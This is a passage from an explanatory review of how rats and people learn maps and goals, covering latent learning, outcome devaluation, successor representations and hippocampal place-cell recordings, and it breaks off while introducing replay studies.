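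It is harder to tell what the rats had learned. A rat may come to avoid dead ends out of something like boredom, because each one leaves it stuck for a moment with the same walls. It would then make fewer errors without knowing where anything in the maze led. Philip Jensen tested this explanation in *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning* (1957), using a maze of hexagonal alleys and movable blocks. In the first experiment, the blocks formed one correct path and several dead ends. Eleven rats explored this maze for six hours while ten others stayed in a smaller one. On the first day after Jensen added food, the explorers covered a median of about 11 stretches of alley to reach it, compared with about 16 for the others. The minimum was eight. The difference that day just missed statistical significance, but the explorers were clearly ahead on the next two days.

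Jensen removed every block for another 30 rats, so the maze had no dead ends and many routes led to the food. The rats that had explored this open maze had no advantage over the others on any of the four test days. On the first day they took a median of five stretches more, though this could have been chance.

The null result in the open maze is awkward for Tolman, because a map should help most where there are many routes. The maze may have been too hard to learn in six hours, but Robert Jensen thought it wasn't, because the rats shortened their routes considerably within ten minutes of running once there was food to find. Fifteen rats in each group is a small sample for a null result, and their scores varied widely. But these studies usually counted errors, and a rat could make few errors either because it knew the layout or because it disliked dead ends. Jensen's *Behaviorism, latent learning,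 and cognitive maps* (2006) reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and found that the mistake of presenting Tolman's map as the only explanation of latent learning had persisted.

Some early designs avoid the problem. Croake describes a 1949 experiment in which Tolman and Henry Gleitman gave rats food in both end boxes of a T-maze until each rat had visited each box nine times. They then carried the boxes to another room, where they fed each rat in one and gave it an electric shock in the other. Two hours later, with the boxes back in place, 22 of 25 rats turned away from the box where they had been shocked. Neither arm was a dead end, and no rat had ever been shocked after running down an arm. The experiment changed the learned value of a place, but avoiding the shock box doesn't require much of a map, because a rat needs only to remember which turn leads to which box.

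Other researchers changed the need instead. Spence and Lippitt let rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty run a Y-maze with food at one end and water at the other. They then made each rat hungry or thirsty, choosing the need that would be met on the side it had not preferred, and the rats took the correct arm more often than chance. When the experimenters switched the needs the next day, the rats did not switch sides, perhaps because one rewarded run was enough to make them repeat a turn. Meehl and MacCorquodale got a positive result from a similar design, but Kendler, who used 12 rats, and Maltzman did not. Philip Jensen called the results of such studies highly contradictory.

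What rats learn without reward also depends on how they explore. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) describes an experiment by Karn and Munn in which some rats left the maze each day when they reached the place where food would later appear. Others explored for as long but left from anywhere. Both groups later learned faster than rats that had not explored, but the first group learned fastest. Menezes and colleagues reproduced this advantage with a simulated agent that learned an SR during 50 unrewarded trials. An SR could explain the advantage because it records where the agent's own habits lead. However, some of the simulated advantage may come from how the researchers imitated the time a rat spends confined in the goal box. They made the agent replay staying at the goal, except when it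 explored without a fixed end point. Latent learning may therefore produce a map that favours some destinations over others, even without reward.

### Making a food less attractive

In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson studied the same question using levers instead of mazes. Their hungry rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food pellet and received a second kind whether they pressed or not. The experimenters then used lithium chloride injections to make some rats ill after eating the earned kind and others ill after eating the free kind. When the rats could press the lever again, this time without getting any food, the first group pressed less than the second.

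Both groups had been ill, so a general effect of illness doesn't explain the difference. The rats also couldn't have learned it during the test, because the lever no longer produced pellets for them to taste. They must have remembered which pellet the lever used to produce. This procedure, called outcome devaluation, changes the learned value of one outcome without changing the drive. It is a clean test of a very short plan, with one action and one result.

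In 1982 Adams reported that practice can abolish the effect. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less once the pellets had made them ill, but rats that had earned 500 went on pressing at the usual rate. The standard explanation is that pressing becomes a habit, triggered by the sight of the lever regardless of what pressing it produces. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams found in 1983 that the way rats earn the food also matters. Rats stayed sensitive to devaluation if the pellets depended on how many times they pressed, but became insensitive if a pellet came for the first press after a variable wait.

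The textbook account, in which a goal-directed action becomes a habit with long training, does not always hold. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla found in 1985 that rats still responded to devaluation after extensive training with several actions and several rewards, perhaps because having a choice kept the outcomes in mind. The evidence that long training produces habits in people is weak. In a 2018 paper subtitled *Five Failures in Experimental Habit Induction*, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported that longer training did not make people less sensitive to a change in an outcome's value. A preregistered study across four laboratories, reported by Eva Pool and colleagues in 2022, found no overall effect of the amount of training, although an exploratory analysis suggested that the effect depended on how stressed the participants felt.

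An animal can form a habit and still keep the knowledge that guided its earlier behaviour. When Étienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross (2003) temporarily silenced the infralimbic cortex, part of the medial prefrontal cortex, in heavily trained rats, the rats became sensitive to devaluation again. They had evidently remembered what the lever produced but stopped using that knowledge. Failing a behavioural test is therefore poor evidence that an animal has no separate store of world knowledge.

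### When the need itself changes

A newly hungry rat often doesn't immediately work harder for a food it knows how to get. It would if its drives directly set the goals it plans for, because hunger would raise the value of every food at once. In experiments that Bernard Balleine published in 1992, rats learned to press a lever for food while they were well fed. When Balleine later made them hungry and tested them without food, they pressed no more than before, unless they had already eaten that food while hungry. Rats that had learned while hungry likewise kept pressing when full until they had eaten the food in that state.

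Balleine and Dickinson call this process incentive learning, and the hungry rats that didn't work harder for sugar water when thirsty were another case of it. A drive such as hunger affects the value of a food only through experience. The rat is hungry and knows that the lever yields the food, but it hasn't yet learned how good the food is when it's hungry. Strictly, it fails the behavioural test, because it doesn't act on the new need at the first opportunity. But a few mouthfuls of the food somewhere else are enough to change how hard it presses, without further practice at the lever, as we would expect if the rat stored the food's value separately from its knowledge of how to get it.

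The salt study by Robinson and Berridge (2013) seems to suggest the opposite. One retractable metal lever slid out before a squirt of salt solution, and another before a squirt of sugar solution. Pressing the salt lever did nothing. Yet as soon as the rats needed salt, they gnawed the salt lever and approached it about as eagerly as the sugar lever.

These experiments differ in both the need and the kind of behaviour. Salt appetite comes with an inborn liking for a particular taste, but rats have no inborn link between hunger and the taste of a laboratory pellet. Approaching a lever that signals salt is Pavlovian behaviour. The signal and the salt arrive together whatever the rat does, and the responses, such as approaching, gnawing and shrinking back, are largely inborn. Pressing a lever to get food is instrumental behaviour, an arbitrary action that the animal performs because of its result.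 In the usual explanation, a Pavlovian signal calls up a memory of the taste, which the circuits for the current need evaluate directly, whereas instrumental choice relies on a stored value that the animal must update by tasting.

Older studies help to separate the two differences, because they kept the salt and changed the behaviour. In 1968 Krieckhaus and Wolf trained thirsty rats to press a lever for salty water. When the rats later lacked salt, they pressed more than rats trained with plain water, even though the lever now delivered nothing. Dickinson found in 1986 that it made no difference whether the salt had depended on the response or had merely arrived in the same box. The extra pressing therefore seems to have come from a Pavlovian attraction to a place associated with salt, rather than from an instrumental action responding immediately to a new need, so the type of behaviour matters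 even when the need is the same. Corbit and Balleine (2003) found a similar division within one sequence of actions. Incentive learning governed the action further from the food, while a Pavlovian signal for food boosted the nearer one.

The slower, instrumental system is more relevant to planning that works with any goal, because most actions on the way to a distant goal have no inborn connection to it. In that system, a new need becomes a new goal only after the animal has learned what the outcome is worth when it has that need.

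### Changing the reward or changing the route

Devaluation experiments can't distinguish an SR from a full model, because both can adjust to a change in reward. Momennejad and colleagues ran two experiments with people to tell them apart. One compared reward revaluation, in which the rewards move but the connections between states stay the same, with transition revaluation, in which the connections change.

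The first experiment had 58 participants, who each played 20 games. In each game they watched two chains of three pictures, each ending in a reward, until they knew which chain ended in the larger reward. They then saw only the second and third pictures of each chain. In eight games, the rewards for the two final pictures were swapped. In eight others, the final pictures kept their rewards, but each middle picture now led to the other chain's final picture. In the remaining four games, nothing changed. Finally, participants said which of the two opening pictures they preferred, without having seen either since learning the original chains.

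Both changes reverse which choice is correct, and a planner that steps through a correct model handles both equally easily. An agent with an SR will get only the first right, because its rows for the opening pictures still predict the old endings.

People's preferences shifted in the right direction after both the reward change and the transition change, but they shifted more after the reward change (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01). Preferences did not shift reliably when nothing had changed, so forgetting can't explain the difference. People also took longer to answer after a transition change than after a reward change.

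The second experiment added policy revaluation because people might simply be worse at learning new connections than new rewards. In policy revaluation, the SR fails even though the connections stay the same. Participants steered a figure through a castle, choosing first between two rooms and then between exits to rooms with rewards. In the policy condition, a large new reward appeared behind an exit that participants previously had no reason to take, which changed the best first choice. They learned about this reward by playing from the second room onwards, then made a single choice from the start of the castle. The analysis excluded 27 of the 115 recruits because they had not learned the task in at least one condition.

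| What changed before the test | Model-free values | SR | Full planner | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewards, with the same later choices still best | No switch | Switch | Switch | Switched most often |
| Connections between rooms | No switch | No switch | Switch | Switched less often |
| Rewards, so that a different later choice became best | No switch | No switch | Switch | Switched less often |

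The odds of switching were about 2.2 times as high after the simple reward change as after the change in connections, and 1.9 times as high as in the policy condition. The connection and policy conditions did not differ reliably. Even after a change in connections, the odds of switching were about ten times those in a control game where nothing had changed. An SR alone predicts no switching after a change in connections. A full planner alone predicts equal performance in all three conditions, and a blend of model-free values with full planning predicts equal but lower performance. Momennejad and colleagues therefore fitted a weighted mixture of SR and full planning, which matched the pattern.

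A mixture has an extra parameter, and for the first experiment the team fitted it to average scores. Averages can't show whether each person blends two methods or some people use one and some the other. The slower answers after a transition change suggest that people sometimes use a more laborious method when they need it. But people could also be updating an SR by replaying remembered steps between the change and the test, which would produce the same partial success.

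Of the three conditions, the policy condition most directly tests whether goals are separate from world knowledge. Only the rewards changed in it, so a planner that worked equally well with any goal would have found it no harder than the simple reward change, but people did find it harder. The map itself may well be neutral, because someone with a perfect map would make the same mistake if they didn't reconsider exits they had once dismissed. Even so, part of what these participants used to plan still reflected what they had wanted earlier.

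### Rats and people in the same maze

William de Cothi and colleagues (2022) directly compared rats and people. Nine rats in a real arena and 18 people in a virtual one had to reach a hidden goal across 25 layouts. The experimenters moved gaps in the floor between layouts, which closed old routes and opened shortcuts. They then compared the paths with those of simulated agents that used model-free values, an SR or a full tree search. Rats and people took very similar paths, and the SR agent resembled both species most closely. The people's paths also shared features with those of the tree-search agent.

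An SR adapts poorly to a new barrier, yet it did best in a maze full of them. This may be because the animals had several attempts at each layout, which gives an SR time to update, and because the comparison scored agents on taking the same wrong turns as a rat as well as on reaching the goal. Gahnstrom and Spiers had already listed complex mazes among the tasks where an SR can account for the flexible behaviour of rats and humans. But the goal in de Cothi's maze never moved, so the experiment tested how animals revise their knowledge of routes and did not test how they would handle a new destination.

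It is also a better guide to rats' navigation than the sunburst maze, in which Tolman's rats appeared to choose a direct path to the food after learning only a roundabout one. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a 2026 meta-analysis, covers 12 studies with 46 experiments that tried to repeat the result, and only a few of them succeeded. In the failures, the rats had no clear preference, or favoured the outermost paths or those next to the one they had trained on. The meta-analysis attributes the failures to training rats in one maze and testing them in another, and does not dispute the wider idea of a cognitive map.

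### Reusing old solutions for new goals

The goal changes once in most of these experiments, but people change goals many times a day. They might cope by choosing among old solutions, as in the scheme of Barreto and colleagues.

In *Multi-task reinforcement learning in humans* (2021), Momchil Tomov, Eric Schulz and Samuel Gershman tested how people choose when their goal changes. Participants made two choices in succession to reach rooms that held different amounts of several resources. The prices of the resources changed from one trial to the next, which changed the goal while the rooms and their contents stayed the same. After practising with some price lists, participants met one they had not seen before. A full planner would work out the best room from scratch, whereas an agent that reuses policies would consider only the rooms its old solutions led to, and would miss a good room that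 none of them had visited. Across three exploratory experiments and a large preregistered one, participants who had learned the task behaved more like the agent that reuses policies.

Sam Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with brain scans in *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*. Their 38 participants learned the best choices for a set of training tasks, then faced new tasks with different rewards. Participants tended to pick whichever of the old solutions earned more reward in the new tasks. Neither simple repetition nor planning with a complete model of the environment could explain these choices. During the new tasks, activity in visual and prefrontal areas carried information about the old solutions. People who showed more of this activity in visual areas reused old solutions more.

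These participants changed their behaviour sensibly when the goal changed, without relearning, so researchers could detect the shortcut of reusing old solutions only by testing goals for which none of those solutions was best. It is harder to say how widely people rely on this shortcut, because both studies gave participants extensive practice on a small set of tasks, conditions that favour storing solutions.

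### Different machinery, the same behaviour

Suppose someone who usually walks to the bakery turns the right way the first time they head for the pharmacy. They may have searched a model of the town, multiplied a stored table of how close places are by a new set of rewards, or noticed that an old route to the post office passes the pharmacy. Someone with years of varied errands could even be relying on one large habit, in which the destination's name is one of the stimuli and a turn is the response. Naming another shop would change that person's goal, even though they do no planning.

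Behavioural experiments can rule out some of these designs if the experimenter chooses the right goals. A walker that relies on an SR will fail when the reward is behind a turning it had always ignored. One that relies on a stock of solutions will fail when the shop is on none of its old routes, and one that relies on the enormous habit should fail when the destination is unlike any in training. Mice can infer the next step in a new sequence of goals, but the strength of such evidence depends on how much the new combinations differ from the practised ones.

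In experiments published in 2014, Gershman, Markman and Otto gave some people a distracting second task while they learned about a change in reward, and those people were less likely to adjust their earlier choices. The researchers concluded that people use their model of the task to replay experience in the background, and that this replay retrains simple stored values. If so, a person who has had a quiet moment can choose correctly from stored values alone, without planning at the moment of choice.

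## Recordings of the hippocampal map when goals move

Behaviour alone often doesn't show what kind of stored knowledge an animal is using. Recordings from place cells give more direct evidence. For the coding test, experimenters keep the surroundings the same and change only the goal. The results look contradictory at first, partly because some experimenters changed how much food a goal gave, some changed where the goal was, and some changed only how practised the animal was at reaching it.

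### A richer goal in the same place

The best evidence for a neutral map is an experiment by Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues (2019), in *Insensitivity of Place Cells to the Value of Spatial Goals*. Six rats learned to find two unmarked zones on the floor of a round arena 76 centimetres across. When a rat waited in either zone for two seconds, an overhead dispenser dropped food, which rolled to an unpredictable spot. This separated the place the rat aimed for from the place where it ate. Searching for the food also took the rat all over the arena, so the experimenters could map each cell's field properly.

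After about six weeks of training, the experimenters varied the reward. In some sessions both zones released one pellet. In other sessions one zone released one pellet and the other released three or none. The rats could learn of the change only from the food, and they came to prefer the richer zone. But the difference in value had no effect on their place cells in either CA1 or CA3, and place fields did not gather at the goals.

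CA1 activity depended somewhat on whether a place was a goal, but not on how good the goal was. Cells with fields elsewhere in the arena also fired while the rat waited in a goal zone, and they fired faster as the wait went on.

This null result doesn't show what happens to the map when a goal moves, because both zones were goals throughout the recordings and the rats always wanted food. A zone that gave no food in one session gave food again in the next, so the rats had good reason to keep track of both. And if only a few percent of cells encoded the value of a goal, an experiment with six rats could easily miss them.

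O'Keefe and Krupic's (2021) review, *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?*, lists an older, more relevant experiment in which Speakman and O'Keefe reversed the goal in a plus-shaped maze and the place fields stayed as they were. The review also lists many results in which the goal did affect place cell firing. For example, when the routes to several goals share a stretch of maze, some place cells in that stretch fire differently depending on where the rat is going. Grieves and colleagues found this with three goals and four routes, although only 4 per cent of their cells were goal cells.

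### Fields that gather at remembered goals

In a 2010 experiment that O'Keefe and Krupic also list, rats had to learn each day where three pieces of food were hidden on a cheeseboard maze, a board full of small wells. The food stayed in the same three wells for 40 trials, then moved to a different set of three the next day. Before and after each day's training, the rats explored the board with no food on it.

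Before training, about 9 per cent of CA1 place cells had fields centred at one of that day's wells. After training, about 20 per cent did, so the fields of roughly one place cell in nine (net) had moved to a goal. The share barely changed in CA3.

To test whether place fields gather at a well merely because the rat eats there, lingers there or runs there by a fixed path, the experimenters put visible markers at the baited wells, so that the rats did not have to remember where they were. These rats ate as much, ran similar paths and spent about as long at the wells, but their fields did not gather there. In another test, a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which neurons need for some lasting changes in their connections, did not stop the fields from gathering during training. Two hours later, however, the fields were no longer concentrated at the goals and the rats had forgotten the wells.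 The gathering therefore seems to be related to remembering a goal.

These changes would have made the rat's position harder to decode using the link between firing and position measured before training. Across the whole CA1 population, firing before and after training was less alike than firing in the two halves of one session. CA3 did not show this drop in similarity, so a stable map was still available one stage earlier in the hippocampus.

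Reward may influence where place fields form. *Place field assembly distribution encodes preferred locations* (2017) reports that CA1 place fields clustered towards rewarded places, and that using light to control midbrain dopamine activity could influence the clustering. But rats can apparently learn a goal without this clustering. *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples* describes rats that learned a new goal well in each session and stopped improving after about six trials, yet their place fields did not accumulate at the goal.

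### A few cells that follow the reward

If the hippocampal map marks where a reward is, some of its cells should change where they fire whenever the reward moves. Gauthier and Tank (2018), in *A dedicated population for reward coding in the hippocampus*, looked for such cells in mice running along a virtual track. The mice got water near the end of the track in some blocks of trials and near the middle in others, while the scenery stayed the same. The researchers imaged nearly 20,000 cells in CA1 and the subiculum.

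| What the cell did | Share of all recorded cells |
| --- | --- |
| Had no field, wherever the reward was | 46.8% |
| Had a field only when the reward was near the end | 17.8% |
| Had a field only when the reward was near the middle | 15.8% |
| Kept its field within 50 centimetres of the same spot | 10.9% |
| Moved its field to an apparently random spot | 7.9% |
| Moved its field with the reward | 0.8% |

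Few cells shifted their firing with the reward, but those that did formed a distinct group. When the reward moved, a cell that had fired near the first site usually either kept firing at the same place in the scenery or followed the reward. About a third of the cells that followed it fired before the mouse reached the water at either site, so they were not simply responding to a drink. When other mice switched between two tracks with different scenery, most place cells remapped at random, but the cells that fired near the reward on one track tended to do so on the other.

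With this arrangement, other brain areas could easily track the reward through one group of cells and the animal's position through another. It is also compatible with a goal-agnostic map, since the reward cells may only mark where the water is.

The more troublesome cells, about 41 per cent of the total, gained, lost or moved a place field without following the reward. Much of this change may be unrelated to the reward. Imaging can miss a weak field, and Golipour and colleagues found that many CA1 cells are unstable even between blocks with the same goal.

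Later work suggests that the group of cells that follow the reward can be larger and less separate than Gauthier and Tank found. Sosa, Plitt and Giocomo (2025), in *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward*, moved a hidden reward and found CA1 cells that kept their fields at the same position relative to it. Together these cells fired in sequences that spanned the whole task, and more cells joined them as the mice learned. Other cells continued to track place. Gauthier and Tank's figure of 0.8 per cent covers only cells that fired close to the reward, so it probably underestimates how much of CA1 follows the goal.

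How CA1 cells encode reward sites also depends on where in CA1 they are. *Different encoding of reward location in dorsal and intermediate hippocampus* reports that in the intermediate part, the same cells fired in anticipation of several reward sites, while in the dorsal part, where most of these recordings come from, the set of active cells changed with the site. In rats that did five tasks in a row, with changes in reward site and surroundings, CA1 cells ranged continuously from pure place cells to pure reward cells.

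### Cells that point towards the goal

Animals usually face their goal as they approach it, which makes it hard to tell whether a cell responds to the goal's direction or to a place on the way. Ormond and O'Keefe (2022), in *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, solved this problem with a honeycomb maze, a set of platforms that the experimenters can raise and lower. The rat waits on one platform until two neighbouring ones rise, steps onto one of them, and repeats this until it reaches the goal. While it waits, it looks around in every direction.

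Ormond and O'Keefe recorded 456 CA1 place cells in five rats. In 142 of these cells (31 per cent), firing depended on which way the rat was facing relative to some fixed point, which they call a convergence sink. Arrows drawn at each platform to show the direction in which such a cell fired most often all point to its sink. Each cell had its own sink, and some sinks lay off the maze, but in four of the five rats they were densest around the goal.

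When the goal moved, the sinks reorganised around its new location. In the four rats that learned the new goal within a session, 33 per cent of place cells had a sink before the move and 23 per cent had one afterwards, and these were mostly different cells. Of the 28 cells that had a sink both times, the sink shifted towards the new goal in 64 per cent. Place fields shifted only slightly towards the new goal, and only in cells with sinks.

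The same cells therefore carried information about both the rat's position, through where they fired, and its goal, through how their firing varied with the rat's heading. More than half of the cells with sinks carried enough information about direction and distance to determine where their sinks were.

These cells are harder to reconcile with a neutral map than cells that mark the water spout. Their combined firing was fastest when the rat faced the goal and slowed the further it turned away. The rat could choose well between two platforms just by picking the direction in which the cells fired faster. Before wrong choices, firing towards the goal was weaker, even in the seconds before the platforms began to rise. CA1 thus seems to carry part of the answer about which way to go, as well as the map from which to work it out. Another brain area may work out the direction and send it to CA1,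 but recordings in CA1 alone can't show whether this happens.

### Reward cells that change while the goal stays put

Goal coding in CA1 can also change when the goal stays the same. In *Predictive coding of reward in the hippocampus*, Yaghoubi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) followed CA1 cells in seven mice for weeks. Each mouse touched a lit square on a screen, waited, then had to choose the square in the other position. If it chose correctly, it ran to a fixed port at the opposite end of the box for strawberry milkshake.

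On average, 8.5 per cent of the cells responded while the mouse drank. Over the weeks this share fell, while the shares that responded to the run to the port and to the touch on the screen rose. The team tracked 225 of the cells that responded during drinking across sessions. Of these, 47 (21 per cent, against 5 per cent expected by chance) fired earlier and earlier relative to the reward, and 28 of the 47 shifted so far that they came to respond to the run or the touch. Signals in dopamine neurons shift in much the same way, from a reward to the cues that predict it.

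The 47 cells are less than 3 per cent of the 1,814 that the team tracked, and 72 per cent of all the tracked cells did not fit any of the three classes. Even so, a brain area that had learned to locate the reward from the activity of these 47 cells would, some weeks later, often locate the screen instead. It is less clear whether a fixed decoder could have kept track of the mouse's position, because Yaghoubi and colleagues fitted their position decoder separately to each session. This tests whether the cells carry information about position on a given day, but not whether the relation between their activity and position stays the same across sessions.

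### How to read place from a mixed code

A single cell's firing can depend on both place and goal without making the two inseparable. Suppose two cells fire at rates

f₁ = 10 + p + g and f₂ = 10 + p − g

where p is the animal's position along a track, and g is 1 if the goal is at the east end and −1 if it is at the west end. Neither cell on its own gives the position. But f₁ + f₂ = 20 + 2p, whatever the goal is, and f₁ − f₂ = 2g, wherever the animal is. Another neuron that adds the two inputs recovers the place, and one that subtracts them recovers the goal.

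A decoder can read place from the activity of many cells, whatever the goal, if changing the goal shifts that activity in a different direction from changing the place. It can then weight the cells so that the effects of the goal cancel out. Golipour and colleagues found that the two directions are nearly at right angles in CA1, which makes place and goal easier to separate.

A fixed set of weights cannot recover the animal's position if a new goal scrambles the place fields. For example, a cell might fire at the west end under one goal and at the east end under another, while other cells' fields also move, in no consistent pattern. The circuit reading the map would then need a signal for the current goal and a separate set of weights for each goal. Such a brain could still behave flexibly among familiar goals, but it would have no weights for a goal it had never pursued.

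A fair version of the coding test would therefore fit a position decoder under one goal and apply it, unchanged, under another. Counting the cells that changed is a poor substitute, because changes in a third of the cells may cancel out, while changes in far fewer could cause errors in a decoder that relies on them. Even a successful decoder would show only that position information can be separated from goal information, and the brain may well use the two mixed together. The weaker firing before wrong turns in the honeycomb maze hints that it sometimes does.

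### Are place cells predictions?

In *The hippocampus as a predictive map*, Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017) argue that place cells encode a successor representation (SR) rather than a map of places, so goals should affect them indirectly, through the animal's habits. DeepMind's *The hippocampus as a 'predictive map'* gives the example of someone leaving work, whose hippocampus might represent that moment by what is likely to come next, such as the commute, collecting the children from school and, later, arriving home.

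In this account, each place cell has a target place. *Rapid learning of predictive maps with STDP and theta phase precession* (George, de Cothi and colleagues, 2023) describes the cell as encoding how much the animal can expect to occupy that place in the near future. Each row of the SR table M describes one present state, and each column describes one cell's field. If the animal always runs from left to right along four places, and γ = 0.9, the cell for the third place fires at 0.81 in the first place, 0.9 in the second, 1 in the third and 0 in the fourth. Its field extends back towards where the animal comes from. If the animal always ran the other way, the same cell would fire at 0, 0, 1 and 0.9.

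The account explains several findings that a plain map of space does not easily explain. Place fields depend on the direction of travel because that direction affects where the animal will go next. They respond to barriers because barriers change where the animal can go. When an animal heads for the same reward from all over a room, the cells for places near the reward should fire over a wider area, because many paths lead there. In *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* (2014), the same three researchers had already derived effects of rewards, barriers and directional habits from the policy alone, without giving the cells a separate reward signal.

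There is similar evidence from people. Ekman, Kusch and de Lange (2023), in *Successor-like representation guides the prediction of future events*, showed 35 people four dots in quick succession, always in the same order, several hundred times. Then they sometimes flashed only one of the dots. Brain scans showed more activity for the dots that normally came after it than for those that came before, in both the primary visual cortex and the hippocampus. In the visual cortex, an SR fitted the responses better than a model in which each dot activates all the dots that usually appear with it.

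However, the best-fitting discount was only 0.14. An SR with that discount gives the next dot a weight of 0.14 and the one after it about 0.02, so it predicts barely more than one step ahead. The viewers also had no choices or rewards. A full model of which dot follows which would make the same forward predictions in this task, so the result shows that the hippocampus makes predictions, but not whether old goals affect them.

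In *Human Hippocampal Neurons Represent Space and Reward Consistent with Successor Representation*, Zhang, Maesta Pereira and colleagues (2025) recorded 113 neurons in surgical patients who played a navigation game with rewards. In one of the game's two sequences, 27 per cent of the neurons had place fields, and nearly all of these fired more as the player approached a goal. An SR could explain this increase, but so could cells that signal closeness to the goal. A separate 11 per cent of neurons varied their firing with the size of the reward at the moment of collection, and might represent the reward list R.

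Some of the rodent results fit the theory badly. On the cheeseboard, rats with marked wells and rats with hidden wells ran similar paths, so SRs built from those paths should also have been similar. Yet place fields gathered at the wells only when the rats had to remember the wells' locations. Yaghoubi and colleagues point out another mismatch. As learning proceeds, an SR shifts fields backwards from the reward, as happened in their mice, but it tends to keep or increase the number of fields at the reward, whereas in the mice that number fell. A model in which reward prediction errors move the fields reproduced both the shift and the fall.

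### Locked doors and the subiculum

A sharper test is to change which places connect and nothing else. Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal place cells encode global location but not connectivity*, built four identical boxes in a square, joined by swinging doors that the experimenters could lock in one or both directions. Locked and open doors looked the same. Five rats foraged in the boxes and moved to another box when a bell rang there. They soon learned which doors were locked, and pushed on them less within the first quarter of a session.

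If place cells encode a successor representation, fields near a newly locked door should change, because the places beyond it are no longer likely to come next. But when the experimenters locked a door in both directions, only 13 of 261 place cells changed in a way that matched the locking, no more than changed between two sessions with every door open. Of the 56 cells with fields close to the locked door, only three changed this way. Locking all the doors in one direction gave similar results in another 161 place cells.

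A defender of the SR could reply that a rat foraging inside a box rarely goes through a door, so short-range predictions would hardly change. This is somewhat convincing for cells in the middle of a box, but less so for those beside the door.

The result also makes CA1's apparent neutrality toward goals weaker evidence for planning that works with any goal. A planner needs to know which places lead to which, but the position and strength of CA1 place fields did not reflect changes in those connections. A code for the animal's location alone can easily stay the same when goals move, because it leaves out most of what a planner would have to combine with them. The rats clearly knew about the doors, so that knowledge must be outside CA1 or in some other feature of its activity.

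*Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping*, published in August 2026, suggests one candidate. In its model, CA1 place cells supply the list of states, and the SR arises one stage later, in the subiculum. The researchers fed simulated place cells with paths that real rodents had taken through square boxes, and the model learned which place-cell activity tends to follow which. Rodents tend to stay near walls, and in one typical session an animal spent 86 per cent of its time in the outer half of the box's area. With these paths, the model's cells developed fields that stretched along walls and into corners, as many real subicular cells do. By the same criterion, 41 per cent of 1,285 recorded subicular cells and 36 per cent of the model's cells counted as boundary cells.

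The predictions that fitted the subiculum also reached much further ahead than those that fitted CA1. This would explain why CA1 seems to represent mostly the animal's current place, and its future places only a little. But the habit in this model is wall-hugging, and no goal moved. Because the case for an SR is now stronger in the subiculum, the locked-door experiment would be well worth repeating with electrodes there.

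### What an old goal would leave behind

If the subiculum carries an SR, the distinction between place and layout matters. Suppose a rat at a junction has gone east on nine trips out of ten because there was food there. With γ = 0.9, the cell for the east arm fires at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 when the rat is at the junction, and the cell for the west arm fires at 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the food then moves to the west arm, the two cells still fire at 0.81 and 0.09 on the next trip, even if the rat already knows about the move. The two values swap only after the rat's habits have reversed and the SR has updated.

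A downstream reader could decode that the rat was at the junction regardless of its goal, because the junction's cell fires at 1 or more in both cases. But the cells for the two arms would give a distorted picture of where the rat could go. Both arms are equally open, and both cells would fire at 0.45 if the rat chose at random. The difference between 0.81 and 0.09 comes entirely from the rat's old preference. Reweighting these two cells can't restore the neutral layout without information about the rat's old policy.

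This trace should be visible only briefly, after the animal has learned of a new goal and before its paths have changed much. A signal for the current goal would change at once, whereas an SR would lag behind. Most experiments with moving goals compare well-practised behaviour before and after the move, but once the animal has practised the new paths, the two accounts predict much the same firing. In the honeycomb maze, for instance, the sinks kept moving closer to the new goal as training continued, which could mean that a goal signal was getting stronger or that an SR was adjusting to new habits. The first few trips after the move would distinguish these possibilities, provided the rat did not update its predictions by replay between trips.

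## Recordings of replay and theta sweeps: exploring the map or planning to a goal

Place cells sometimes fire for places where the animal is not. When a rat sits in one corner of an arena, the cells for a string of places leading to the opposite corner may fire in sequence within a tenth of a second. Such sequences, called replay, occur mostly during pauses and sleep, together with brief bursts of activity known as sharp-wave ripples. While the rat moves, its place cells and grid cells produce shorter sequences, one in each cycle of the theta rhythm, which repeats 6 to 12 times a second. These theta sweeps start near the rat and run outwards.

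Replay and theta sweeps are the closest thing yet recorded to an animal searching its map. If the brain plans with the same mechanism for every goal, these sequences should follow the same rules whatever the animal wants, and only their destinations should change.

### From spikes to a path

Researchers first measure how fast each cell fires at each place while the animal runs around. They then take a window of a few hundredths of a second, count the spikes from each cell, and work out which place would best explain them:

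P(x | spikes) ∝ Π f_i(x)^n_i × exp(−Δt Σ f_i(x))

Here f_i(x) is the usual firing rate of cell i at place x, n_i is the number of spikes it fired in the window, and Δt is the window's length. The product raises the probability of places where the cells that fired are usually active. The exponential lowers the probability of places where many spikes should have occurred but did not. The formula assumes that the cells fire independently.

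Suppose one cell usually fires 20 times a second at the near end of a track and twice a second at the far end, and another cell does the reverse. One spike from the second cell and none from the first favours the far end by 10 to 1, and two spikes from the second cell favour it by 100 to 1. Repeating the estimate as the window slides forward a few milliseconds at a time gives a path.

The method always produces an estimate, even from noise, so researchers also run it on shuffled data for comparison. It is also less accurate in short windows, which contain fewer spikes. In *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026) located a rat with a median error of 13 centimetres using windows of 200 milliseconds, but they needed windows of 14 to 28 milliseconds to follow a sweep.

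### Replay that leads to a remembered goal

*Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals* (Pfeiffer and Foster, 2013) provides the best-known evidence that replay serves planning. Four rats searched a two-metre-square arena with 36 wells for liquid chocolate, which was in the same "home" well on every other run and in an unpredictable well on the runs between. The home well changed each day, and the unpredictable wells never repeated during the first 19 trials of a day, so every trip home in those trials joined a start and a goal that the rat had not combined before.

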